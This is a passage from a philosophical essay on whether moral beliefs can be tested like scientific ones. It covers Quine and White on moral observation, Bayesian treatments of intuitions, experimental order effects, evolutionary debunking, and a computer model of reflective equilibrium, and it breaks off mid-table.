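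Alican finds four complaints in the passage, about evidence, justification, truth and objectivity. Science keeps some claim to truth as correspondence with the facts because it is linked to observation, while ethics has only coherence, the fit of moral beliefs with one another. Quine found it "a bitter irony" that theories on quite useless topics have empirical controls and the difference between good and evil has nothing comparable. The philosopher Jay Campbell reads Quine as also holding that moral sentences are neither true nor false, but Alican thinks the texts support both readings, and that Quine cared more about whether observers agree.

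### Why "It's raining" passes

Quine built that agreement into his definition of an *observation sentence*, which Sinclair (2011) sets out in *Morton White's Moral Pragmatism*. Some sentences, such as "It's raining", "It's getting cold" and "That's a rabbit", are true on some occasions and false on others. Such a sentence is an observation sentence if sensory stimulation leads every speaker of the language who is present to the same verdict on it. Conditionals connect a theory to observation by joining two observation sentences, one describing a set-up and the other a prediction, as in "When this paper goes into that jar, it turns red." Two chemists with rival theories can both dip the paper and agree about its colour.

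Quine then tried "That's outrageous", supposing that everyone in the community condemns certain acts on sight, such as beating a disabled person or stealing a wreath. The sentence still fails, because people also apply it to acts that they can judge only with information other witnesses lack. If two people watch a man drive away in a car, the one who knows that he has just stolen it from a nurse on night duty will be outraged, and the other won't. Looking harder at the car won't make them agree. Witnesses seldom differ in this way over "It's raining", though Quine admitted that the difference is one of degree.

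These two witnesses differ in factual information that one could tell the other. So Quine's test detects something other than the normativity gap, which would remain even after they had shared everything they knew.

### The mother and the fetus

White's reply starts from Quine's own *holism*, the doctrine that we test beliefs against experience in groups. When a prediction fails, logic shows only that at least one belief in the group that produced it is false, not which one. White saw no reason to exclude moral beliefs from the group, or moral feelings from the experience that tests it. Garver, reviewing White's 2002 book *A Philosophy of Culture*, quotes his view that the moralist has to organise "a flux composed of both sensory experiences and feelings of moral obligation", whereas the scientist's flux contains only sensory experiences.

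White's example is an argument about an abortion, which runs roughly as follows.

- A. Anyone who takes a human being's life does something they ought not to do.
- B. The mother took the life of a fetus in her womb.
- C. Every living fetus in a woman's womb is a human being.
- D. So the mother took a human being's life.
- E. So the mother did something she ought not to have done.

Suppose the mother feels she has done nothing wrong. She can't keep both that feeling and the whole set of beliefs. White compares her with a scientist who deduces that a strip of litmus paper will look red and then sees green. With some details added to the litmus test, their options correspond as follows.

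| What gives way | The mother | The scientist |
|---|---|---|
| A general principle | Taking a human life is not always wrong | Acid does not always turn litmus red |
| A particular fact | She did not take the fetus's life | The liquid was not acid |
| A classification | A fetus is not a human being | The strip was not litmus |
| Logic | One of the inferences is invalid | One of the inferences is invalid |
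| The experience itself | Her feeling misled her | The strip only looked green |

White accepts that a moral feeling can change a description, which is the oddest consequence of his view. The mother may be so sure of the principle, and so sure that she did no wrong, that she gives up C and stops calling a fetus a human being. Her conscience then seems to decide a question of biology. This seems less strange if "human being" in C already means something like "a creature whose life we must not take", but then C is partly a moral claim.

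Sinclair adds that although White speaks of feelings confirming moral judgements, on a strict reading of Quine, observation can only refute. If the mother had felt guilty, her guilt would not have supported A. Only the absence of guilt counts as evidence, and it counts against the set as a whole.

### Sensations and emotions

In his 1986 reply, Quine granted that White's scheme was plausible on its own terms, then asked what it would take to use it. Suppose two factual beliefs conflict with a moral one, and we want to know which to drop. We should trace each belief's observable consequences, meaning the conditionals it implies between observation sentences. The factual beliefs have such consequences, but the moral belief has them only if some observation sentences are moral. The best candidate Quine could think of was "That's outrageous."

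This rests on a difference between sensation and emotion. Anyone with working eyes who faces the red strip has the sensation of red, but whether a witness feels outrage depends on both the scene and what the witness believes about it. Oyedola and Oyedola (2012) report in *On Gibson's Defence of Quinean Ethics* that Quine thought White could equate the two only through a false analogy or by inventing a sixth sense for morality.

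White focused on Quine's admission that sentences can be more or less observational. If an observation sentence needs the assent of most speakers instead of all, "That's outrageous" qualifies in the best case. Quine also relaxed the requirement for small groups of scientists, who agree on reports that outsiders could not make. White pointed out that a physicist may say "That's green" because an instrument shows a certain wavelength, which again relies on information most people lack. He borrowed the philosopher Nelson Goodman's argument that even "This looks red" can be withdrawn if enough other beliefs count against it. Reports of feeling can be withdrawn in the same way, so White saw no difference in kind between them and reports of observation.

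The last of these replies is correct but gives White little support, since a report can be fallible without being evidence of anything. The wavelength example is better, but the physicist's extra information is available to anyone who takes the training and reads the dial, and people who do so end up agreeing. White would have to show that moral training works like this for people who start from different moral views.

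Pihlström (2011), in *Morton White's Philosophy of Culture*, is sympathetic to White but objects that relativism follows if moral observation depends on what most members of a community are disposed to say. A community where most people feel outrage at a marriage between castes would have observed that such marriages are outrageous, while a community without that feeling would not. White accepted a degree of cultural relativism. Pihlström also doubts that the flux can always be put in order, because a person may feel bound both to kill and not to kill, and then no revision removes the conflict. Alican's objection is simpler. Other people can see what the mother did, but they have no access to her feeling, so it can't serve as a shared checkpoint.

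### Consequences, cruelty and "That's bad"

Owen Flanagan, another naturalist critic of Quine, looked outside feelings for the missing check on moral beliefs. He argued in 1982 that the test of a moral code is what happens when people live by it, and that a theory of the good life can fail in practice, as a bridge design can. According to Oyedola and Oyedola, one of two replies by Roger Gibson, a leading interpreter of Quine, was that Flanagan had exaggerated Quine's holism by writing as if only consistency, caution about changing one's mind and the needs of practice constrained belief. Quine allowed that observation sentences have empirical content individually. Flanagan answered that feedback from practice already included observation.

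Gibson's other reply is stronger. Practice can show that a rule serves some end, but some ultimate ends must remain "unreduced, and so unjustified". Olowoniyi, in *W.V.O. Quine on Ethics and Correspondence Theory of Truth*, makes the same point with the example of respecting one's elders. People respect their elders because they accept a rule that they ought to, so the results of the practice can't independently test the rule. Alican generalizes the objection by arguing that we can observe consequences but need moral standards to tell the good ones from the bad. For example, a city can measure how many lives a lower speed limit saves and how many hours it adds to travel, but these measurements don't establish whether the lives saved are worth the added hours.

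Müller (2020), a more recent holist, gives an example in *Neopragmatist epistemology for ethics and the sciences* of observation refuting a moral outlook. Suppose you believe that your gardener is morally faultless and that killing a human being is always wrong. These beliefs imply that the gardener has not killed the cook, so if you see the gardener killing the cook, at least one of them is false. Müller concludes that moral convictions can yield predictions, and that someone firmly convinced of the gardener's virtue might reasonably distrust a detective's evidence against the gardener.

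The logic is sound, but what "faultless" implies about the gardener's conduct depends on which moral rule we accept. Under the rule against killing, it implies that the gardener does not kill, while under a rule that forbids killing anyone but tyrants, it implies only that anyone the gardener kills is a tyrant. If we drop the word and describe only who did what to whom, nothing we see will favour either rule. Müller grants that observation matters more in the sciences than in ethics. In ethics, as the example shows, observation either corrects our opinion of the gardener or makes us choose between that opinion and the rule.

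Flanagan returned to observation sentences in 1988 and complained that Quine's comparison was unfair, because "outrageous" is a very general word and speakers apply narrower ones such as "cruel" more consistently. He proposed a sentence calling it cruel of a man to torture a disabled person, which he thought was nearly as good an observation sentence as "That's a rabbit". Campbell objected that this sentence combines two, "That man is torturing someone" and "That's cruel", and that assent to the second still varies with what speakers know.

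Sinclair thinks Campbell's objection came too late, because Quine accepted in his later work that all observation sentences depend to some extent on background beliefs, so that kind of dependence can't disqualify moral sentences. Quine still needed a class of *highly observational* sentences, about which people are rarely deceived and whose use a child can largely learn from the right stimulation. Sinclair thinks "That's outrageous" fails this test and "That's cruel" probably does too, but "That's bad" passes, because a child can learn much of its use just from how parents respond to what is going on.

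White's feelings of obligation don't pass this test. On White's own account, moral principles connect what people sense to what they feel. The mother knows what happened and applies the principle to reach a verdict, and her feeling is part of that verdict. A report of such a feeling therefore depends heavily on beliefs, and nobody could learn to make it from stimulation alone. Sinclair still gives feelings a supporting role, as something else our moral beliefs must cohere with, and regards White's position as largely vindicated.

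"That's bad" raises a difficulty, however. If two families teach their children different words for rabbits, the children will still pick out the same animals. But if only one family teaches that eating pork is bad, the two families' children will judge the same plate of food differently. They may mean different things by "bad", in which case neither group has observed anything the other denies. If they mean the same thing, one group is wrong, and looking at the plate won't reveal which. Sinclair cites Quine's remark that careful teaching accounts for the uniformity of moral values. Such teaching would explain agreement within a community equally well whatever is in fact bad, which is the worry Harman raised about upbringing.

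### Why a feeling should count

In White's example, statements A to E imply that the mother did something she ought not to have done, but not how she will feel about it. The example therefore needs a sixth statement before her feeling can contradict the other five.

- F. If the mother had done something she ought not to have done, she would feel that she had.

The litmus test also has a hidden premise, that a red strip would look red to this scientist. The scientist can check it by looking at other red things, asking colleagues what they see, or measuring the wavelengths of light the strip reflects. To check F in the same way, we would need acts that we already know to be wrong, so that we could see whether the mother feels bad about them. We could identify those acts only by our moral standards or by other feelings, so Quine's original charge applies to F too.

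White's view therefore moves the normativity gap to F without closing it. Unless F is added, the mother's feeling is as probable on one theory of value as on another. A theory on which her act is wrong, combined with F, predicts that she will feel guilty, so the absence of guilt counts against the theory. Anyone who accepts F can test moral beliefs this way. But someone who thinks people often fail to feel guilty when they should can drop F, keep the theory and fit the same observations.

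Müller defends White with a comparison to physics. Physicists prefer beautiful theories, and many treat ugliness as evidence that a theory is false, although nobody can say why nature should suit human taste. If physicists can trust their sense of beauty without a justification, we might trust love and compassion in ethics. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks that science relies only on observation. But physicists can test their beautiful theories, so if their taste had regularly led them to ones that predicted badly, they could have found out and stopped relying on it. We have no such record of predictions for compassion, unless we have already settled which of the judgments it led us to were right.

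According to Pihlström, White regarded his method as a rule for testing beliefs, comparable to a statute that a legislator makes out of a custom. The rule could be repealed, but only on the strength of a very powerful argument. On this view, feelings count as evidence because people resolve to accept them as evidence. Pihlström then imagines someone who reads Kant and comes to feel that moral obligation goes beyond any feeling of obligation. By White's rule, this feeling is evidence against the rule itself.

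## Moral intuitions treated as noisy measurements

White's test of moral beliefs needed the premise that people who do wrong feel that they have done wrong. Taken strictly, this is surely false. The economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Beckstead use a weaker premise. They treat a *moral intuition*, a judgement about a case that seems true without being inferred from a principle, as a noisy measurement. Some intuitions are wrong, but if most are right, a collection of them can favour one theory of value over another. Step 3 of the argument then fails, because the intuitions people have are more probable under some theories than under others.

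### Drawing a line through the intuitions

Hanson (2002), in *Why Health Is Not Special*, compares moral theorising with fitting a curve to points on a graph. A straight line will usually miss most of the points by a little, while a complicated enough curve will pass through every one, so the scientist has to decide how much of the scatter comes from the thing measured and how much from measurement error. In ethics, the points are intuitions about what to do in particular cases and the curves are sets of principles. Each hypothesis combines some principles with an account of how intuitions go wrong, and its score is its prior times its likelihood. Priors usually favour simpler principles. The more error one expects in the intuitions, the less a closer fit raises a hypothesis's score, and the more often simpler principles score highest.

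Beckstead (2013) adopts this framework in a doctoral thesis on the importance of the far future. Beckstead says that intuitions are data in the ordinary sense, not by analogy, and that the ordinary rules of evidence apply to them.

One of those rules is to avoid *overfitting*, which means choosing a curve so flexible that it follows the errors as well as the pattern. Suppose someone has intuitions about ten cases and two are mistaken. They can easily construct a theory that agrees with all ten by adding an exception for every awkward case, but its principles will then contain both mistakes, which will carry over to new cases. Beckstead's example is a person torn between two accounts of when one may harm some people to help others. One is the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a foreseen side effect. The other is a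 more complicated set of principles in the style of the philosopher Frances Kamm, which fits intuitions better. If this person learns that intuitions are less reliable than they had thought, they should move towards the simpler doctrine.

Scientists can usually catch overfitting by collecting more data, since the overfitted curve will miss the new points. This check is much weaker in ethics, where the new data are more intuitions. If a mistake is systematic, people will make it again in similar cases, and a theory that fits the mistake will predict their reactions better than the true theory does. Beckstead avoids this problem by aiming to predict true values, such as a person's actual height, instead of the next measurement. But this requires some idea of how far off the measurements are.

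### Two theories and three cases

Two theories of when to kill are the *ban*, which forbids killing one person as a means of saving others, and the *head count*, which requires whatever leaves the most people alive. They disagree about three cases: killing Harman's patient in Room 306, whose organs would save five others; pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people; and killing one person when that is the only means of saving a city of a million. Suppose your intuitions side with the ban about the patient and the footbridge, and with the head count about the city.

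Suppose also that intuitions are right 80 per cent of the time and that their errors are independent, so a mistake about one case doesn't make a mistake about another more likely. If the ban is true, two of your intuitions are right and one is wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.128. If the head count is true, two are wrong and one is right, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.032. Your intuitions are four times as probable if the ban is true, so they multiply the odds in its favour by four. That factor depends on the assumed reliability.

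| How often intuitions are right | Probability of your intuitions if the ban is true | Probability if the head count is true | Shift in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.128 | 0.032 | 4 to 1 for the ban |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.125 | None |
| 20% | 0.032 | 0.128 | 4 to 1 for the head count |

Harman's argument implies that moral intuitions about yes-or-no questions are right 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than a coin toss. If they were right only 20 per cent of the time, it would be sensible to believe the opposite of each intuition.

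The same arithmetic shows how fit trades against simplicity. Suppose the ban takes 3 more bits to write down than the head count, so it starts at odds of 1 to 8. At 80 per cent reliability, each case by which the ban leads multiplies its odds by 4, so a lead of two cases puts it ahead. At 60 per cent, each case multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so the ban needs a lead of six.

Beckstead uses this kind of reasoning against philosophers who reject a theory because of one striking counterexample. If the intuition behind the counterexample comes from a process that is right 60 per cent of the time, a theory favoured 9 to 1 over its rival is still favoured 6 to 1 afterwards. Some counterexamples deserve more weight. Average utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare, implies that a hell full of people in agony gets better if we add many more people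 in slightly less agony. Beckstead thinks this is enough reason for most of its supporters to abandon the theory, since they had been thinking about the quality of good lives and had never considered such a case.

Independence matters as much as reliability. Beckstead imagines a compass that errs at random but points north on average, so anyone who watches it long enough can find north. Then someone notes where the needle points at one moment and resets the compass to favour that direction. Watching it longer now only gives a more precise measurement of the wrong direction. Likewise, if your intuitions about Room 306 and the footbridge are always either both right or both wrong, they count as one reading. The ban and the head count then have one case each in their favour, and the odds don't change.

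### Where the 80 per cent comes from

None of the three intuitions contains any information about how often intuitions are right. Someone who thinks that accuracy rates of 80 per cent and 20 per cent are equally likely has to average the top and bottom rows of the table. The three intuitions then have a probability of 0.08 under both theories, so this person learns nothing from them about which theory is right.

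The difficulty is again the normativity gap. If intuitions are 80 per cent reliable, the ban gives your three intuitions a probability of 0.128. If they are 20 per cent reliable, the head count gives them the same probability. Cases on which the theories agree break the tie only if we assume that the shared verdict is correct. For example, both theories, filled out in any sensible way, condemn killing a stranger for fun. Nearly everyone's intuition does too, which suggests that intuitions are reliable, but only if the condemnation is right. Consider a theory that reverses every verdict of the ban, so that it recommends killing strangers for fun and condemns leaving them alone. If intuitions are 20 per cent reliable, this theory fits every intuition about every case exactly as well as the ban does at 80 per cent. People dismiss it because it is monstrous, but that is a moral judgement and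 not a failure of prediction.

The 80 per cent is therefore a *normative assumption*, a premise about value or rationality that a method needs and cannot learn from its data. Hanson and Beckstead both openly put expectations about error in the prior, and Beckstead says that nobody can produce priors mechanically. Their framework makes the assumption easy to find and shows how much depends on it. It also explains why, as Hanson points out, two people with the same moral intuitions can end up with very different principles. Someone who expects small, rare errors accepts nearly every intuition, while someone who expects large errors relies on a few general principles.

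### Galileo's telescope

One objection is that moral philosophy, unlike science, doesn't rest on observation. Beckstead replies by describing someone who wants to know whether every differentiable function is continuous (it is) but can't prove it. This person has a test for continuity that fails 20 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, running the test 100 times on one function will give a nearly certain answer, since about 80 of the results will agree. This is a fair reply to the objection, but a mathematician can find out the test's failure rate by running it on functions already proved continuous.

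The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium* (1998) that nobody can check intuitions the way scientists check their instruments. He grants that moral philosophers otherwise follow the same procedure as scientists. They build a theory to account for observations, dismiss some observations as noise, and change the theory when they can't plausibly dismiss the rest. (Philosophers call the end point, where judgements and principles fit each other, *reflective equilibrium*.) Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* recounts Cummins's main example. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, critics asked whether the telescope had created them. The proper response was to point the telescope at something whose size, shape and distance people already knew, and see what distortions it introduced.

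To calibrate intuitions in this way, we would need correct answers that didn't come from intuition. Experts' intuitions can't supply them, because nobody has calibrated those either. Cases on which everyone already agrees don't help, because they can't show whose intuitions are more reliable. Cummins thought the only remaining source was a complete theory of the subject, accepted on grounds such as simplicity. But anyone who had such a theory could use it to answer the questions directly, so intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

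### The same case in a different order

One reply is that we can at least check whether intuitions are consistent. If a scale gives a different weight each time the same person steps on it, we can tell it is faulty without knowing the person's true weight.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman ran this kind of check on professional philosophers. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012), they asked people to judge pairs of cases and varied which came first. One pair was the footbridge case, which they called Push, and Switch, in which one can divert the trolley onto a side track where it will kill one person instead of five. People who saw Push first tended to condemn it and then rate Switch as equally bad. People who saw Switch first tended to accept it but still condemn Push. The order affected philosophers as much as other participants.

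In a larger follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman questioned 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The share who rated Push and Switch the same was 24 per cent when Switch came first and 45 per cent when Push did. The order affected philosophers about as much as the others, and the instruction to reflect didn't reduce the effect. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share was 26 per cent when Switch came first and 56 per cent when Push did.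 This was a larger change than among the other philosophers, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

Wording had a greater influence. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless officials act. They can save 200 for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 32 per cent chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and 79 per cent chose it when the same options were described by how many would die. The figures for non-philosophers were 43 and 83 per cent. Some psychologists suggest that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the difference reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, because the answers moved towards 50 per cent when the scenario came second, even though its wording was the same.

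It is less clear that order also changes the principles philosophers accept. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that, in the original study, 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect if they had seen Switch before Push, and 46 per cent if they had seen Push first. When the experimenters ordered two pairs of cases to shift endorsement the same way, the gap widened to 70 against 28 per cent. The larger study didn't reproduce this result, with endorsement at 59 per cent after one order and 62 per cent after the other. The effect on judgements about cases has held up better. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed it.

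These numbers put an upper limit on how reliable the participants' intuitions were. Suppose there is one right answer to whether pushing the man is worse than switching the track. If pushing is worse, then 76 per cent of participants were right in one order and 55 per cent in the other, an average of about two thirds. If the acts are equally bad, the figures are 24 and 45 per cent, an average of about one third. Either way, fewer than 80 per cent of the answers were right. But we can't tell from the inconsistency which answer is right, so we can't tell whether the intuitions did better or worse than chance.

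Even the claim that order effects are errors depends on a judgement that order is morally irrelevant. Hardly anyone disputes that judgement, but others like it are more open to dispute. Beckstead describes an experiment in which people could help one of two refugee programmes, each of which would save 4,500 lives. They preferred the programme in a camp of 11,000 to the one in a camp of 250,000. Beckstead counts this as a mistake because the number of lives is the same and dividing a large camp into smaller ones wouldn't create stronger obligations. Someone who thinks that rescuing a larger share of a community matters in itself would consider the preference correct. Beckstead acknowledges that calling a pattern of reasoning a bias is partly a normative claim.

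### Agreement across countries

A second reply to Cummins is that intuitions must be tracking something if people who have never met share them. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) provides the largest body of evidence on whether people do share them. Visitors to a website saw three trolley cases in random order and chose what a man in the picture should do. The analysis covered 70,000 people, in ten languages, from countries where at least 200 visitors had answered all three. Averaged across countries, 81 per cent said he should sacrifice one person to save five in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge. In Loop, the trolley goes onto a side track, where one person's body stops it before it can reach the five.

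The order was the same in all 42 countries, although the levels varied. The sample was not representative, since visitors chose to take part and about a third of them were young, college-educated men. But this bias alone is unlikely to have produced the same order everywhere.

Agreement of this kind would be strong evidence if people's errors were independent. But Awad and colleagues think the common order reflects basic processes in human thinking, and if they are right, the 70,000 people may share the same errors. Averaging many people's judgements, which is roughly what a system trained on such judgements does, removes the errors that differ from person to person and keeps those that everyone shares. Shared errors can also come from a profession's history. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Mike Otsuka suggested that moral philosophers accept turning the trolley in cases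 like Loop partly because they first met such cases alongside Switch. When Otsuka showed students the footbridge case first, followed by a looping version of it, most of those who gave an opinion judged the killing in the looping version impermissible.

The variation between countries might also arise because some people's answers reflect what is socially safe to think, whether or not it is right. People endorsed the sacrifice more often in countries where it is easy to form new relationships and replace old ones, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 for the three cases. Other experiments have found that people have less trust in someone who endorses such sacrifices, and Awad and colleagues suggest that holding an unpopular opinion is riskier where friends are hard to replace.

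Philosophers agree more about cases than about theories. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey of 1,785 philosophers, 23 per cent of those invited. In the trolley cases, 63 per cent said one should switch the track and 13 per cent said one should not, while 22 per cent said one should push the man and 56 per cent said one should not. The theories divided respondents more evenly. Deontology, which puts duties and prohibitions first, was accepted or leaned towards by 32 per cent, consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, by 31 per cent, and virtue ethics, which starts from good character, by 37 per cent. Some respondents chose more than one theory, and the shares who chose only one were 20, 21 and 25 per cent respectively.

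Hanson's account would lead one to expect this. People with similar data can still draw different curves if they disagree about simplicity and error. The philosophers surveyed do disagree about error, or at least about method, since 50 per cent counted intuition-based philosophy among the most useful or important methods and 29 per cent rejected it. The data also depend on whose intuitions one collects. About half of the website's visitors would push the man, compared with 22 per cent of the philosophers, although the wording of the question and the type of people who answered also differed.

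### Checking sight by touch

Irikefe's main reply to Cummins is that perception would fail the same test. An optician checks a patient's eyes with a chart, but the optician has to see the chart too. Anyone who checked the optician's eyes also relied on sight, so the chain of checks has to begin with eyes that nobody has checked. Cummins's own example has the same flaw, since people knew the size and shape of the objects used to test the telescope only by looking at and measuring them. Nobody concludes that sight is useless, so the lack of an outside check can't be enough to discredit intuition.

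The philosopher Brian Weatherson had pointed out that perception, unlike intuition, divides into several senses, and we can use each to check the others. Irikefe replies that this only uses one uncalibrated instrument to calibrate another, like testing a platinum thermometer with an untested mercury one.

Irikefe is right that no check on perception avoids circularity, but some circular checks can fail. A person who sees a step and puts a foot down will either meet the step or fall. If sight and touch had usually conflicted, we would have learned that at least one was unreliable, and their agreement is hard to explain unless both respond to the same objects. A sceptic can still imagine a world with all the same sensations but no objects. We can ignore that possibility, as we can Sturgeon's world without protons, because it makes no difference to what we should expect or do. The theory that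 reverses the ban also doesn't change what we should expect, but it greatly changes what we should do.

A more promising version of the reply does not require a complete list of correct answers. The philosopher Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that scientists often calibrate an instrument on part of its range, then use what they know about how it works to extend the result. Galileo, for example, could test his telescope on towers but had no independent view of lunar mountains, and his opponents used this against him. Weinberg and colleagues thought philosophers did not understand how intuition works well enough to justify such an extension. Irikefe disagrees, and proposes starting from everyday judgements, such as that a particular act is kind or cruel. Irikefe argues that their reliability extends to judgements about philosophical cases that could easily happen, because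 people use the same ability in both. Experiments then show which cases produce stable answers. In one of Irikefe's examples, someone has a true belief only by luck. Researchers presented this story in 23 countries, and between 70 and 90 per cent of people in each denied that the belief was knowledge.

In a 2015 study by Guy Kahane and colleagues, people who endorsed sacrificing one person to save several also tended to be more lenient about business misconduct, such as an executive padding an expense account by about $3,000 a year. The correlation was 0.25. If leniency about cheating is a sign of poor moral judgement, this is weak evidence against pushing the man off the bridge. Most people would accept that premise, which is much less contentious than any verdict about the bridge. At most, partial calibration seems to let us test disputed moral judgements against ones that nobody doubts.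 We still need the undoubted judgements even when people's answers are stable, because a population can be stably wrong.

### Where the intuitions came from

Beckstead's case for distrusting moral intuitions begins with history. For centuries, people were confident in moral views about slaves, women, foreigners, children and animals that now seem appalling. Even great philosophers held such views. Aristotle endorsed slavery, and Kant defended harsh views about women and about children born outside marriage. Beckstead infers that we probably make comparable errors ourselves, even where we feel sure. The argument uses present-day moral opinion to identify past errors, but it doesn't require that opinion to be correct. As with the order effects, if people then and people now were equally confident and contradict each other, confidence is a poor guide to truth whichever of them was right.

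Hanson looks for signs that particular intuitions are in error, and takes two from philosophers. One is that an intuition has an accidental origin. If you learned that an experimenter had implanted your moral views at random, you would trust them less. The other is a hidden bias towards oneself or one's group, as when slaveholders sincerely believed that slaves couldn't cope with freedom. Hanson argues that intuitions about health care show both signs. In his theory, our ancestors cared for sick allies largely to prove their loyalty, and care took this role because it happened to be a rare, large use of resources. People still feel that denying someone care is uniquely wrong, and believe this feeling comes from concern for the patient's health, but Hanson thinks they pay little attention to whether the care works.

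Hanson advises setting the suspect intuitions aside, fitting principles to the others, and applying those principles to health care, much as one might use the reliable readings on a graph to draw a curve across the unreliable ones. If enough intuitions are suspect, this could lead to a very simple theory such as utilitarianism. The advice is reasonable for anyone who accepts the two signs of error. Hanson says these signs are open to question, and they do carry assumptions about value. For instance, Hanson would put more trust in an intuition that most intelligent social species would evolve, such as the intuition that one should keep promises. But evolution reliably producing an intuition shows only that the intuition is useful to such species.

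The philosopher Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) extends this worry to all moral intuitions. Natural selection has deeply shaped what human beings value. For example, we think it good to care for our children, and ancestors who thought so left more descendants. Street asks moral realists how these evolutionary pressures relate to the moral truth. If there is no relation, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had led us to the truth. If there is a relation, the realist presumably has to say that selection favoured people who could detect moral truths. Street thinks this is bad science, because it is simpler to suppose that certain judgements led people to act in ways that helped them reproduce, whether or not the judgements were true. Street concludes that realism is mistaken and that what is valuable depends on what creatures like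 us value.

In terms of the example, Street argues that a realist has no reason to think intuitions are more than 50 per cent reliable. David Enoch replied on the realists' behalf that our beliefs can be reliable even if the truth didn't influence them. Selection led our ancestors to value what helped them survive, so if survival is at least somewhat good, their beliefs about value would tend to be true.

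Street objects to such replies because evolution would have made us think survival is good whether or not it is, so the realist is relying on one of the judgements in doubt. Enoch's defenders can reply, as Irikefe does about sight, that nobody can test all their judgements without using any of them. Even if we accept this, the premise that survival is good determines which row of the table applies. Beckstead notes that some serious thinkers, including Schopenhauer, have wondered whether the suffering in the world outweighs the good. A pessimist who believes it does, and concludes that survival is bad, can accept all of Enoch's biology and still put the reliability of our intuitions about survival below 50 per cent.

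## Computer models of reflective equilibrium

Attempts to check moral intuitions keep ending in comparisons with other moral judgements. Some philosophers think that justification consists of making such comparisons until everything fits. Nelson Goodman described the procedure in the 1950s for rules of logic. We give up a rule if it licenses an inference we refuse to accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. Goodman admitted that this looks circular but called the circle "a virtuous one", as Freivogel (2023) recounts in *Virtuously Circular*.

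John Rawls brought the procedure into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named its end point *reflective equilibrium*. Rawls starts from *considered judgements*, which people make confidently and not, for example, while upset. In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person's judgements and principles fit each other. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, which the philosopher Norman Daniels promoted, both must also fit the person's background theories, such as those about rational choice or the origins of moral beliefs.

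Critics complain that reflective equilibrium is too vague to assess because it doesn't specify when to revise a judgement to fit a principle and when to revise the principle instead. In response, *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a model precise enough to run on a computer.

### Seven sentences

In the model, a topic is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, with a fixed set of arguments that determine which sentences follow from which. A person's *commitments* are the sentences they accept. A person can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but their commitments can contradict each other in less obvious ways, and they can have no view on some sentences. A *theory* is a consistent set of sentences from the same list, called its principles, and its content is everything that follows from them. The commitments a person starts with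 take the place of observations, which the model doesn't represent.

Beisbart and colleagues test the model on seven abstract sentences. The implications between them happen to fit the dispute between the head count (save the most lives) and the ban (never kill as a means of saving others). Two of the sentences can stand for these principles, which contradict each other, and the other five for judgements about cases.

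| Judgement | On the head count | On the ban |
|---|---|---|
| One ought to switch the trolley to a track where it kills one person instead of five | True | Open |
| One ought to push the man off the footbridge to save five | True | False |
| One ought not to kill two people as a means of saving one | True | True |
| The doctor ought not to cut up the patient in Room 306 | False | True |
| One ought not to kill one person as a means of saving one other | Open | True |

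A person might accept all five judgements and have no view yet about either principle. The judgements are consistent with one another, but each principle contradicts one of them and leaves another open.

### Three goals and a weighted sum

The model scores every combination of commitments and theory on three goals. Each score is 1 minus the square of a shortfall, so a small shortfall lowers the score only slightly, and each further increase of the same size lowers it by more than the last.

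- *Account* measures how well the theory fits the current commitments. A commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1 to the shortfall, and an implication on which the person has no view adds 0.3. The model then divides the total by the number of sentences, here 7.
- *Systematicity* measures simplicity. The shortfall is the number of principles minus 1, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content, so a theory with a single principle scores a perfect 1.
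- *Faithfulness* measures how far the person has moved from where they started. Each starting commitment they have dropped or reversed adds 1, and the model again divides by 7. New commitments cost nothing.

Without faithfulness, a person could pick any simple theory and adopt whatever it implies. The overall score is a weighted sum, in which Beisbart and colleagues set the weights at 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10:

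Score = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

The procedure first holds the commitments fixed and searches all consistent theories for the one with the highest score. It then holds that theory fixed and searches all possible sets of commitments for the highest-scoring set. It alternates between these two steps until neither changes anything. If several options tie for the best score, it keeps the current one if that is among them, and otherwise picks at random.

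For the person with the five judgements, one run goes as follows.

| Step | What changes | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The theory becomes the ban plus the judgement about switching | 0.970 |
| 2 | The person accepts the ban, rejects the head count and reverses their judgement about the footbridge | 0.987 |
| 3 | The theory loses the judgement about switching, so only the ban remains | 0.991 |
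| 4 | The person gives up the judgement about switching and has no view on it | 0.992 |
| 5 and 6 | Nothing | 0.992 |

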